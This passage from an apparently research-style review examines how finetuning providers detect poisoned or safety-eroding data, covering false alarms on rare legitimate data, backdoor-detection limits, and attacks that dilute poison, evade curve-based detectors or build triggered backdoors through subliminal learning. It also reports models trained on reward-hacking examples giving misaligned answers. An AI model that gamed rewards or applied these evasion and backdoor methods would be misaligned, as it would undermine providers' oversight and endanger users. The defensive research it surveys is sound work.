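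Accuracy fell much more on the test photos that depended on particular memorized examples. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 888 such photos among the 10,000 in the test set, and 774 of them depended on a single training photo. Removing the training photos that the 888 depended on cut overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, but accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. A customer who checked only the average would see a slight decline. The strongest links between training and test photos were between near-duplicates, but more than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of those were between photos that looked alike but didn't come from the same set of photos.

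*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppressed memorization during training on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training photos, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. A model may therefore need memorization to learn a kind of example even when the file contains dozens of them. Suppressing memorization may also make a model worse at handling new combinations of rare features, since *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can help with these.

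### Attempts to separate rare from noisy

In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) looked for a change to training that would separate atypical examples from mislabeled ones. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the photos were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had shuffled labels. They ranked the photos by the probability the network gave to each photo's label. In ordinary training, the atypical and mislabeled photos overlapped heavily, and by the end the ranking couldn't distinguish them.

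Data augmentation better separated rare photos from randomly labeled ones. The researchers randomly flipped and cropped the photos, so the network saw a slightly different version each time. These variations give the network more evidence about a rare kind of photo, but they don't help it predict a random label, which follows no pattern. The best results came from augmenting every photo for three epochs, then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities. D'souza and colleagues show the separation in plots of the rankings, but don't report an error rate that a provider could use.

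A provider could try the same with text by paraphrasing the examples that the model finds hard, but fluent harmful answers would probably end up in the same group as the rare legitimate examples. The method distinguishes between examples the model can learn and examples it can only memorize, and fluent harmful answers are easy to learn from paraphrases.

In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) classified examples by comparing them with probes, which are examples whose category is already known. They added 250 probes of each category to the training data and recorded every example's loss after each epoch. They then assigned each new example the most common category among the 20 probes with the most similar loss curves.

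On ImageNet, the method was 81.9% accurate on the four categories that were easiest to separate, which included typical and atypical photos. It was about 78% accurate on all six categories, which also included photos with random labels and photos from outside the dataset. If accuracy on the first four stayed the same, it was about 70% on the other two. Both overall results are good compared with guessing, which would be right 25% of the time with four categories and 17% with six. The 81.9% figure leaves out photos with wrong labels, and neither figure gives the rate at which the method mistakes a rare photo for a mislabeled one.

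The probes also helped find minority groups in two photo datasets. They did at least as well as a method that looks for photos the network hasn't yet fitted early in training, but Siddiqui and colleagues needed a whole validation set with known groups as probes. They tested only images, and they warn that the method fails if two categories have similar curves, as harmful text and rare legitimate text easily could.

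More recent work has improved the detection of wrong labels but hasn't solved this problem. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty alone couldn't reliably separate mislabeled photos of moles from difficult photos with correct labels. A better sign was how often the model's prediction matched the recorded label during training. The prediction usually didn't match for mislabeled photos, but sometimes did for difficult ones. This measure wouldn't separate the two tickets in the earlier invented example, because the model's predictions matched neither label for the first three epochs and both labels after that.

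*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) changed the loss function. With 10% of CIFAR-100's labels wrong, the margins of clean and mislabeled photos overlapped moderately in ordinary training and much less with the new loss. That comparison groups all the clean photos together, so the rare ones could still have had margins close to those of the mislabeled ones.

### Which text detectors flag too often

Some of the closest evidence on training-based detectors comes from Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*. They tested four detectors, including the area under the margin, on 19 text and tabular datasets, using simple linear models. As they removed more of the examples that the detectors scored as least trustworthy, they lost examples from small classes faster than the rest.

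One dataset contained text messages labeled by simple keyword rules, and about 90% of the messages were legitimate. The five messages that the margin method ranked as most suspicious were all labeled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. Chibane and colleagues then calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right on a separate set of examples. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had missed. Across the datasets, calibration stopped small classes from disappearing faster, and a few dozen examples were enough for it to help.

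Calibration corrects for the size of a class, but a large class may still contain rare kinds of text. For example, the calibrated detector flagged a legitimate, correctly labeled message that switched from English to another language halfway through. Calibration also assumes a fixed list of labels, which written answers don't have.

Researchers have measured unequal removal more often for filters that read text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studied African American Language in pretraining data. Most of the 16 filters it tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language. Its counts for C4, a collection of web pages, imply that a word blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those a classifier had labeled African American Language. The 37% is only a rough guide, because native speakers found features of the dialect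 in fewer than half of the documents they checked.

The direction of the bias depends on the filter. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, one word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two text-quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of Western men than of Western women, 15.1% versus 12.7% for one filter and 44.6% versus 33.1% for the other.

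Guardrail models, which a finetuning provider might well use, have similar problems. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared how often several systems flagged web sentences that mention transgender and cisgender people:

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word list of sexual terms | 48.5% | 76.8% |
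| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All of these sentences had already set off at least one of four filters, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary text, and the ratios might differ too. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers had oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably raised that figure. In the sample's health text, one filter flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, and Qwen3Guard marked it as controversial.

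There seem to be no comparable measurements for malware reports or legal evidence, or for curve-based detectors on customers' finetuning files.

### How a low average can hide the problem

Suppose a file contains 10,000 harmless examples, 200 of them rare. A detector flags 80 of the rare examples and 118 of the others.

| Group | Examples | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 118 | 1.2% |
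| Rare | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All harmless | 10,000 | 198 | 2.0% |

The rare examples make up 2% of the harmless data but 40% of the false alarms. Lowering the overall false alarm rate could increase the rate on rare examples. A second detector that flagged 100 rare examples and 50 common ones would lower the overall rate to 1.5% but flag half of the rare data.

A fair evaluation therefore has to report the false positive rate for each rare group at the cutoff the provider will actually use. Researchers should define the groups before running the detector, so that they can't pick groups on which the detector happens to do well. Each group also needs enough examples to estimate its rate precisely. A random sample of 500 harmless examples from this file would contain about 10 rare ones. If the detector flagged four of those 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 69%. If it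 flagged 80 of all 200 rare examples, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

Recall for each group also matters, because a detector that never flags Welsh text has no false alarms on Welsh tickets, but an attacker could get harmful examples past it by writing them in Welsh. The evaluation should also finetune a model on the filtered file and test it on each rare group, since Feldman and Zhang's results show that average accuracy can hide most of the damage.

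### Ways to protect rare data

Second-round forgetting is an attractive way to reduce false alarms on rare data because rarity hardly affected forgetting time in Maini and colleagues' photo experiment. If a model is slow to forget an example, a provider could take that as a reason to doubt that the example is mislabeled. It wouldn't prove that the example is safe, because a model can be just as slow to forget a harmful one.

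Probe sets are more directly useful. A provider could collect known-harmless examples of malware analysis, clinical advice and text in several languages, then check how often its detector flags each group. It could raise the cutoff for a group with too many false alarms, but the detector would then miss more harmful examples in that group if their scores are similar to those of the harmless ones. The main limitation is that the provider has to think of each group in advance and find examples of it.

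The same limitation affects training methods that protect small groups. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested two of them on a safety filter for image-generation prompts in six language varieties. One gives every variety an equal share of the training data, which is often impractical for dialects with little suitable text. The other keeps the unequal data and trains the filter to reduce its loss on whichever variety has the highest loss, but this method still needs some examples from every variety.

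Human reviewers can use information that a curve doesn't contain, such as the customer's business and the purpose of a document. In the worked example, a reviewer would have to read 198 harmless examples plus any harmful ones the detector flagged, which is manageable for one file. But the reviewer might need to know Welsh or pharmacology, and the records may be confidential. People also disagree about what is harmful. In a study by Stranisci and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on 85% of decisions, but agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance.

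Down-weighting keeps suspicious examples in the file but reduces their effect on training. Antibody does this within each batch, and *LiLAW* (2025) learns how to weight easy, moderate and hard examples. For a rare example, down-weighting may have nearly the same effect as removal. In the earlier gradient calculation, a lone example had a total of 1 on the first step, and each of 50 similar examples had 25.5. If the provider gives them all a weight of 0.1, the totals fall to 0.1 and 2.55. The model might then not learn the lone example at all in a three-epoch job, but it would still learn a group of 50 poisoned examples more than twice as fast as a lone example at full weight.

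### Are safety-eroding examples outliers too?

If safety-eroding examples tend to be outliers, safety and the customer's needs do partly conflict, because the same example could be correct and useful to the customer but weaken the model's refusals. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that harmless outliers weakened Llama 2 7B's safety far more than random harmless examples did. However, their outliers were examples with an unusually strong effect on their own loss, which don't necessarily cover rare subjects or use rare dialects.

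Other results suggest a weaker link. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Guan and colleagues' Self-Inf-N score ranked harmless data by risk poorly, and the DataShield results suggest that ordinary examples cause much of the damage. Researchers could check the overlap by comparing direction scores for examples from known rare groups with scores for common examples of similar length.

When rare but legitimate examples also make a model less safe, the provider may not have to remove them. In Guan and colleagues' tests, adding as few as five safety examples to the finetuning set consistently reduced the harm from training on outliers. A provider could keep a hospital's unusual clinical examples and add refusals of clearly dangerous requests. It would then need to check that the model still answers the hospital's own questions about overdoses.

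## Whether an attacker can give poison ordinary curves

An attacker may try to get past the provider's detector, unlike a hospital that uploads unusual clinical notes. An attacker who knows that the provider watches training curves could look for poison whose curves resemble ordinary data's. Most detection results so far come from data that nobody had adapted to the detector under test.

### Careless customers and deliberate attackers

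Nguyen and colleagues designed Antibody for customers who add harmful data intentionally or unintentionally. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) considers only a deliberate attacker, who chooses the harmful examples and their share of the file but doesn't need to know the model's architecture or parameters. Such an attacker may also know nothing about the detector.

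A careless customer's harmful examples don't change in response to a new detector, so one that catches 80% of the toxic replies in last year's chat logs will probably catch about the same share in this year's. A deliberate attacker can adapt to the detector, so recall measured on old attacks may be far higher than recall on new ones.

Careless customers and attackers also call for different feedback. A careless customer needs to know which examples the provider flagged, to remove them or explain why they are legitimate, but the same list would show an attacker what to change.

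### The case for the defender

Poisoned examples can change a model's behavior only by changing its weights during training. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *TraceGuard*, a filter for image-text data. They argue that a small set of poisoned examples needs a strong collective influence on training, which depends on how often the attack's pattern occurs and whether the gradients of the examples containing it reinforce one another. An attacker can hide an odd word or a mismatched caption without weakening the attack, but reducing that influence would weaken it.

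To test this, they weakened five attacks while keeping the share of poison fixed, and measured six features of the data, such as repeated phrases and disagreement between an example's image neighbors and its text neighbors. The stronger the attack, the further the poisoned examples lay from the clean ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, a standard score for how well each image matched its text found at most 13% of the poison in any attack, while the best single feature found all the poison in one attack but only 28% in another.

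These features come from fixed, pretrained encoders, so the experiment supports the general argument but doesn't test training curves. The best evidence that the argument applies to curves is that models tend to learn strong backdoors early. But poisoned examples can influence a model collectively without that influence being visible in any one of them. The argument that an attacker can give poison ordinary curves starts from this possibility.

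### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. In the first of two ImageNet examples, they pasted hats onto some of the training photos of cats and left the labels alone. The trained model then leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a photo of something else. The hat works as a trigger, yet a photo of a cat in a hat is a plausible training example, and its "cat" label is correct.

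In the second, they changed nothing in the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo made an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", because the model had learned to rely on that feature. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of deliberately inserted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

If a photo with a hat that an attacker added and a photo with a hat that was really there are the same training example, they have the same curve. They differ only in someone's intention, which the data doesn't record. A product code that always gets the same stock reply raises the same difficulty in a finetuning file, because either an attacker or an honest customer could have put it there.

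Every backdoor detector therefore relies on an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues group earlier defenses by whether they assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model, that triggers are small, that poison doesn't help the model on clean data, or that common features are enough for good accuracy. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* assumes that models learn poison first. An attacker who knows what a defense assumes can try to defeat the defense by designing poison that violates the assumption.

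Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit. Their detector sees the whole training set and even knows the exact distribution of clean data, and must decide whether the set contains poison. It has to work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by at most a fraction $\beta$. If $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible examples and $\alpha$ the error rate, where guessing gives 0.5, then for large $|\mathcal{X}|$ the training set must contain at least about

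$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. Suppose an example is just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the overlap is at most 1%, and the provider accepts a 10% error rate. The bound is then about $4 \times 10^{22}$ examples. It applies to training curves too, since a provider computes them from the same dataset.

Under the theorem, some combination of clean data and attack defeats any detector meant to work in all cases, but that combination may look nothing like a real customer's file. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. So the provider has to make an assumption about the data or the attack, and the useful question is how hard it is for an attacker to violate it.

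### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker can't violate for free. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin on examples that have the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with the same number of examples. A successful backdoor needs a low margin without poison and a high one with it, so the margin must rise steeply at some point as poison is added. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for choosing the weaker one.

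To measure strength, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each usually on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then estimated how much including each photo in training raises or lowers the margin on every other photo. The detector searches for groups of photos that raise one another's margins unusually strongly and removes the photos that appear most often in such groups.

They tried this in eight setups with 1.5% to 10% poison. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Without a defense, accuracy on photos with the trigger ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. After the detector removed the top-scoring 10% of photos (20% in one setup), accuracy on triggered photos was 83.1% to 85.1%, close to the accuracy on clean photos. The removals lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method did slightly better in six setups and worse in the other two, where accuracy on triggered photos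 was 82.3% and 71.3%.

These are good results, but at least 85% of the removed photos were clean when only 1.5% of the photos were poisoned. No provider could train 100,000 models for each customer. Rare data could also set off the detector. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photo of it helps the model a lot.

In one setup with 5% poison, the assumption failed. The networks were trained on half the dataset, which already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When many examples have the same effect on a model, each of them can look unimportant. In a direct test of the assumption, the AUC was 0.61, and it rose to 0.99 when the networks were trained on random 30% subsets instead. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which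 photos were poisoned.

### How many examples it takes to stay below a threshold

Suppose a behavior appears once training has moved the model a total distance $D$ in some direction, and a detector flags any example that contributes more than $t$. If the contributions simply add up, $n$ equal examples contribute $D/n$ each, and all of them stay below the threshold when

$$n > \frac{D}{t}$$

With $D = 6$ and $t = 0.02$, more than 300 examples are enough. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises the number to more than 600, but it also flags more harmless examples. If the contributions of harmless examples follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, a threshold of 0.02 flags about 2.3% of them and a threshold of 0.01 flags about 16%.

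In a file with 5,000 ordinary examples, 301 poisoned ones make up less than 6% of the total. A customer with a legitimate use for 200 examples would attract attention by uploading 500. File size therefore limits dilution mainly in small jobs. Providers that accept very large files let an attacker dilute the poison further.

The number of poison examples needed also depends on the other data in the file. If the 5,000 ordinary examples together push the model back by 2, the poison has to contribute 8, which takes more than 400 examples. If they push it forward by 2, the attacker needs just over 200. The second case is plausible for safety, since Wang and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning data moved models steadily in their danger directions. The attacker may not be able to predict either effect without the provider's model.

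The attacker also doesn't normally know $t$ or the direction the provider measures, but could learn something about both by submitting one file after another and seeing which are accepted. A provider can slow this down by limiting repeat submissions and giving new accounts less detailed feedback, but this also makes it harder for honest customers to fix their files.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a formal counterpart in which the training method itself limits each example's influence. A differentially private learner adds randomness so that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$. Let the attacker's cost be a number, never negative, that measures how far the finished model is from the one the attacker wants. To cut its expected value to $1/\tau$ of what it was, the attacker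 has to change at least

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln \tau$$

examples. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, cutting the cost to a tenth takes at least 24. Unlike $D/t$, this is a minimum that holds for any attack, and 24 examples may not be enough. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks did work once the attacker could change enough examples, though less well than the theory allows. A cap on influence therefore gives good protection against a handful of poisoned examples and progressively less against hundreds.

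The simple sum also leaves out any effects that examples may have only in combination. Davies, Winsor and colleagues found in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checks on single examples have a basic limit, because data that looks harmless can still teach harmful behavior.

### Tests against attackers who know the defense

Five defense papers report tests against an attacker who knew how the defense worked. Two of these defenses use the speed of learning directly, and both held up well on images. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) separates examples by how much their loss falls late in training. An attack designed to remove that difference succeeded 99.8% of the time without the defense and 1.4% with it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on poison being learned quickly. The defense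 cut the success rate of an attack meant to slow that learning from 99.99% to zero.

Those results show that changing the curve is harder than it sounds, at least for the attacks tested. But the same people built the defenses and the attacks, and they had little reason to keep improving an attack that had failed.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) had a more mixed result, also on images. The defense missed many poisoned examples, but those carried only a weak trigger, and it caught most of the examples with a strong one. The defender's argument predicts this trade-off.

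Li and colleagues' tests show that evading detection doesn't always weaken an attack enough to make it fail. Adapting the poison in one attack cut TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but also cut the attack's success rate without a defense from 87.40% to 8.07%. Another attack lost some strength when adapted, but recall fell to 12.67% and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

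Only one of the five tests used an ordinary language model. In that test, Zhao and colleagues tried to dilute the unusual gradients that GradSentry looks for, but GradSentry still found every poisoned example in all four question-answering datasets. They limit their claim to that kind of attack and leave open whether a stronger attack aimed directly at GradSentry's score would succeed.

Two other papers report no such test. Alex and colleagues warned that attackers could imitate clean loss curves but didn't test BaDLoss against this, and Khaddaj and colleagues tested their detector on standard attacks. All seven papers deal with backdoors, so none shows whether an attacker could hide overtly harmful or safety-eroding examples from a curve-based detector.

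Independent tests are usually harsher. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested *Anti-Backdoor Learning* against many attacks on CIFAR-10. Three of these attacks are designed to evade detectors based on a model's internal representations, and two of those three come from earlier work by Qi and colleagues. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

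| Attack | Designed to evade detectors? | No defense | *Anti-Backdoor Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | No | 100% | 7.7% |
| Blended pattern | No | 93.5% | 6.9% |
| Dynamic, with a trigger that varies by photo | No | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| TaCT | Yes | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Adap-Patch | Yes | 100% | 99.9% |
| Adap-Blend | Yes | 84.8% | 95.1% |

The defense failed against all three evasive attacks, though none of them targeted the loss. Qi and colleagues explain that these attacks make the link between trigger and label more complicated, so the network no longer learns it first. Evasion can't be the whole explanation, because the defense also failed against Dynamic, which isn't one of the three. Qi and colleagues kept the share of poison as low as each attack allowed, which probably also slowed learning. It hardly matters to a provider whether an attacker avoids early learning on purpose or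 by accident.

### Keeping the second dataset secret

The attacker has to hand over the data before the provider decides what to do with it. Qi and colleagues call this the defender's "home field" advantage, and they criticize earlier methods for wasting it by simply training on the poisoned data and hoping the poison stands out.

The paper's own method, confusion training, continues training on the suspect data together with a small set of clean examples that get new random wrong labels at every step. This breaks the network's normal associations but leaves the one between trigger and label, since the clean examples don't contain the trigger. The method then flags the suspect examples to which the network still gives their original labels. Across 20 combinations of attack and dataset, including the evasive attacks, it found at least 94% of the poison with a false positive rate of at most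 3.5%.

Those figures depend on 2,000 clean examples. With 250, the false positive rate reached 21.4% in one case, and it was 12.5% on a dataset with no poison. A finetuning provider would need clean examples that resemble each customer's data, and many customers don't have 2,000 examples in total.

Second-round forgetting could use the same advantage. If the provider picks the second dataset after the upload, and changes it from job to job, an attacker can't tune the poison against it or learn much from repeated attempts. But an attacker can still guess that a safety-minded provider will use refusals of dangerous requests, and poison that teaches some other kind of harm would go undetected whichever refusals the provider picked. Pichler and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on how many clean examples the defender keeps hidden, so secrecy can't produce a detector that works against every attack.

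Changing the dataset also changes which examples the model forgets, so an honest customer's file might pass one week and fail the next. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much secrecy helps a forgetting-based detector, or of how much less consistent it makes the detector's verdicts.

### Combining signals with opposite blind spots

Detectors for early-learned and late-learned examples miss opposite kinds of poison, so using both leaves the attacker a narrower range of curves that avoid detection. Adding a direction score restricts the attacker further, because each example must then look ordinary in its effect on safety as well as in its curve. In the earlier calculation, if passing the direction check halves each example's maximum contribution to the attack, the attacker needs twice as many examples.

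Using two detectors together catches less additional poison than their separate miss rates suggest. If each missed 20% of the poison independently, together they would miss 4%, but an attacker who knows both will look for examples that pass both, so the misses won't be independent. Using both can also increase false alarms. If each flags 3% of harmless examples, discarding everything that either one flags could remove up to 6% of the customer's harmless examples.

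TraceGuard offers the best evidence for combining signals. It ranks every example in five ways and looks for examples near the top of several rankings. Over 19 attacks on image-text data, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, while the best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. How it combines the rankings also matters. In a test on five attacks, the full method kept attack success rates at or below 3.2%, but simply averaging the six features' rankings left them between 23.9% and 100%, because an attack that stands out on one feature can look average overall.

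Even so, the little poison that a filter misses can be enough for an attack to succeed. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison in one attack, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time after filtering. It also missed the poison in another attack at every tested share below 5%, where a provider is most likely to need help. On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when the sources were mixed. GradSentry, which uses a single signal, removed an average of 2.8% in its own test on clean data, but more than 10% on one dataset.

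### Testing groups of examples

Dilution works because the detector judges each example separately. A test that adds up the examples' contributions can still detect the poison. If a file contains the 5,000 ordinary examples, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 301 poisoned ones that together contribute 6, chance variation in the sum over the whole file has a standard deviation of about 0.73. The poison therefore shifts the sum by more than eight standard deviations, although no poisoned example crossed the threshold of 0.02. If the provider could pick out the poisoned group, for instance by clustering similar examples, the shift in that group's sum would be about 35 standard deviations.

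This assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. If honest customers' files differ in their average contribution by 0.001 per example, the sum over a file of this size varies by about 5, so a total of 6 is not unusual. The provider therefore needs to know how far a harmless file of the same size and kind would move the model. It may have hundreds of earlier jobs to compare for a common task such as sorting support tickets, but it may have none for a malware analyst's reports.

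Clustering reduces this problem because the provider can compare one part of a file with the rest. But it also singles out the Welsh tickets and the stock replies, and an attacker can respond by making the poisoned examples less alike. That should weaken an attack that depends on one shared trigger. It may do much less to weaken an attack that aims only to erode refusals, since many unrelated kinds of ordinary data already erode them.

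*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* has a language model agent investigate the finetuning job, instead of relying only on checks of single examples. The agent doesn't need poison to have an unusual curve, but it can miss a backdoor if none of its tests includes the trigger.

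## Harm that comes from examples in combination

Adding up the contributions of separate examples only works if each example has an effect of its own. Clarke and colleagues describe what they call homeopathic learning, in which poisoned examples do almost nothing alone but create a backdoor when the file also contains clean examples of the same kind. A detector can't classify such an example in isolation, because the harm depends on what else is in the file.

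### Number lists that teach a model to answer in German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs have no visible connection to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so none of these poisoned examples contained a German word. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then finetuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked them everyday questions.

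After ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned lists, the model never answered in German. After ten epochs on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it didn't. In Gemma 3 4B, another small model, adding the clean lists raised the rate of German answers to prompts containing the name from zero to 98.7%.

The extra training steps that come with a larger file don't explain the result. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, the rate stayed at zero. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4.0%. They didn't repeat this check for the smaller mixtures.

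The effect needs a trigger. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the model gave no German answers in any of nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%. The effect also needs enough poisoned examples in each batch. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the rate of German answers stayed at zero in every run with batches of 16, 32 or 64, but reached 24% in two of three runs with batches of 256. The provider's choice of batch size can therefore determine whether a file creates a backdoor.

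### The same pattern in other data

Three further experiments don't involve subliminal learning. The table gives the share of responses that show the unwanted behavior. The last column is for models trained on the mixed data and tested without the trigger.

| Experiment | Poison alone | With clean data | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona from bird names | at most 10.0% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
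| Misalignment from reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the bird experiment, 600 poisoned examples gave Michael bird names that went out of use after the 19th century, and 20,000 clean ones gave other users current names. Qwen3-8B then answered Michael's general questions as if it were living in the 19th century. To check the effect of training length, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma on a file of the same size for the same number of steps, but with only 100 poisoned examples. An automatic judge found the persona in 7.7% of answers, compared with 77.3% for 600 poisoned examples. These rates are probably too high, because a human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of a sample of the answers the judge had counted.

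In the reward-hacking examples, an assistant games a stated criterion, for instance by filling a definition with keywords because the user scores keyword density. Each example's system prompt gave passing the grading script as the only goal. This technique, called inoculation prompting, involves openly requesting the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked to. The clean examples were the model's own answers under an ordinary prompt.

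Every file had 970 examples, so training length was the same. With 20% poison, the model gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt. For example, it told one user to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so the increase is real but much smaller than in the other experiments.

For the digit classifier, the poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7. The researchers tested the patch on 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 made the patch about six times as effective, although the network now trained on each poisoned image about 8 times rather than 38. Adding clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the patch's success rate to 6.2%.

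*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by contrast, had found that clean data made little difference to backdoors. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that their results come from small models and datasets they constructed. Nobody has shown the effect in a real customer's file.

### Why clean examples strengthen the trigger

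Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits data while penalizing large coefficients. In every poisoned example, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) occur together, so either could account for the trait. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the parts of the trait that the model attributes to each, with the full trait set to 1. Leaving out random noise, training on $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples minimizes

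$$n_p(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples and the second the error on the clean ones, where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalize changes to the original model. The penalty $a$ is much smaller than $c$ because the task is a prominent feature of the prompt and the trigger is a single name. Everyday questions contain the name but not the task, so the trait that appears there is

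$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

With 5,000 poisoned examples and the values Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the trait divides as follows:

| | Poison alone | With 100,000 clean examples ($q = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to the task | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Attributed to the trigger | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Not fitted | 0.01 | 0.23 |

When the file contains only poison, linking the trait to the task is thirty times easier for the model than linking it to the name. The model links it to the task, and the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples, when added, show the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name.

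The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't strengthen the backdoor. As predicted, replacing the clean lists with Alpaca's general instructions reduced the German rate to zero. In the reward-hacking experiment, however, the rate with Alpaca was 9.7%, somewhat above the 6.7% for poison alone. Harmless examples that contain the trigger should weaken the backdoor. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* similarly reports that putting harmless examples under an inoculation prompt can weaken the link between the prompt and the unwanted trait.

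Measurements of the model's activations fit this account. Training Qwen3-8B on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved its activations slightly toward German for every name tested, though the model never answered in German. Training it on the mixture moved them about six times as far toward German for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

The regression is a plausible but incomplete account of why contrast matters. Gemma learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data, which should be impossible under the formula. The formula also doesn't include batches.

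### How a harmless answer can carry a trait

Subliminal learning requires the two models to start from the same weights, or nearly so. Suppose the teacher, the model that writes the data, differs from the student by a small change $\delta$ in its parameters. If $J$ describes how the outputs on a training prompt change with the parameters, the gap between the two models' outputs is about $J\delta$. A training step that reduces the squared gap moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, and the inner product of that move with $\delta$ is

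$$\delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

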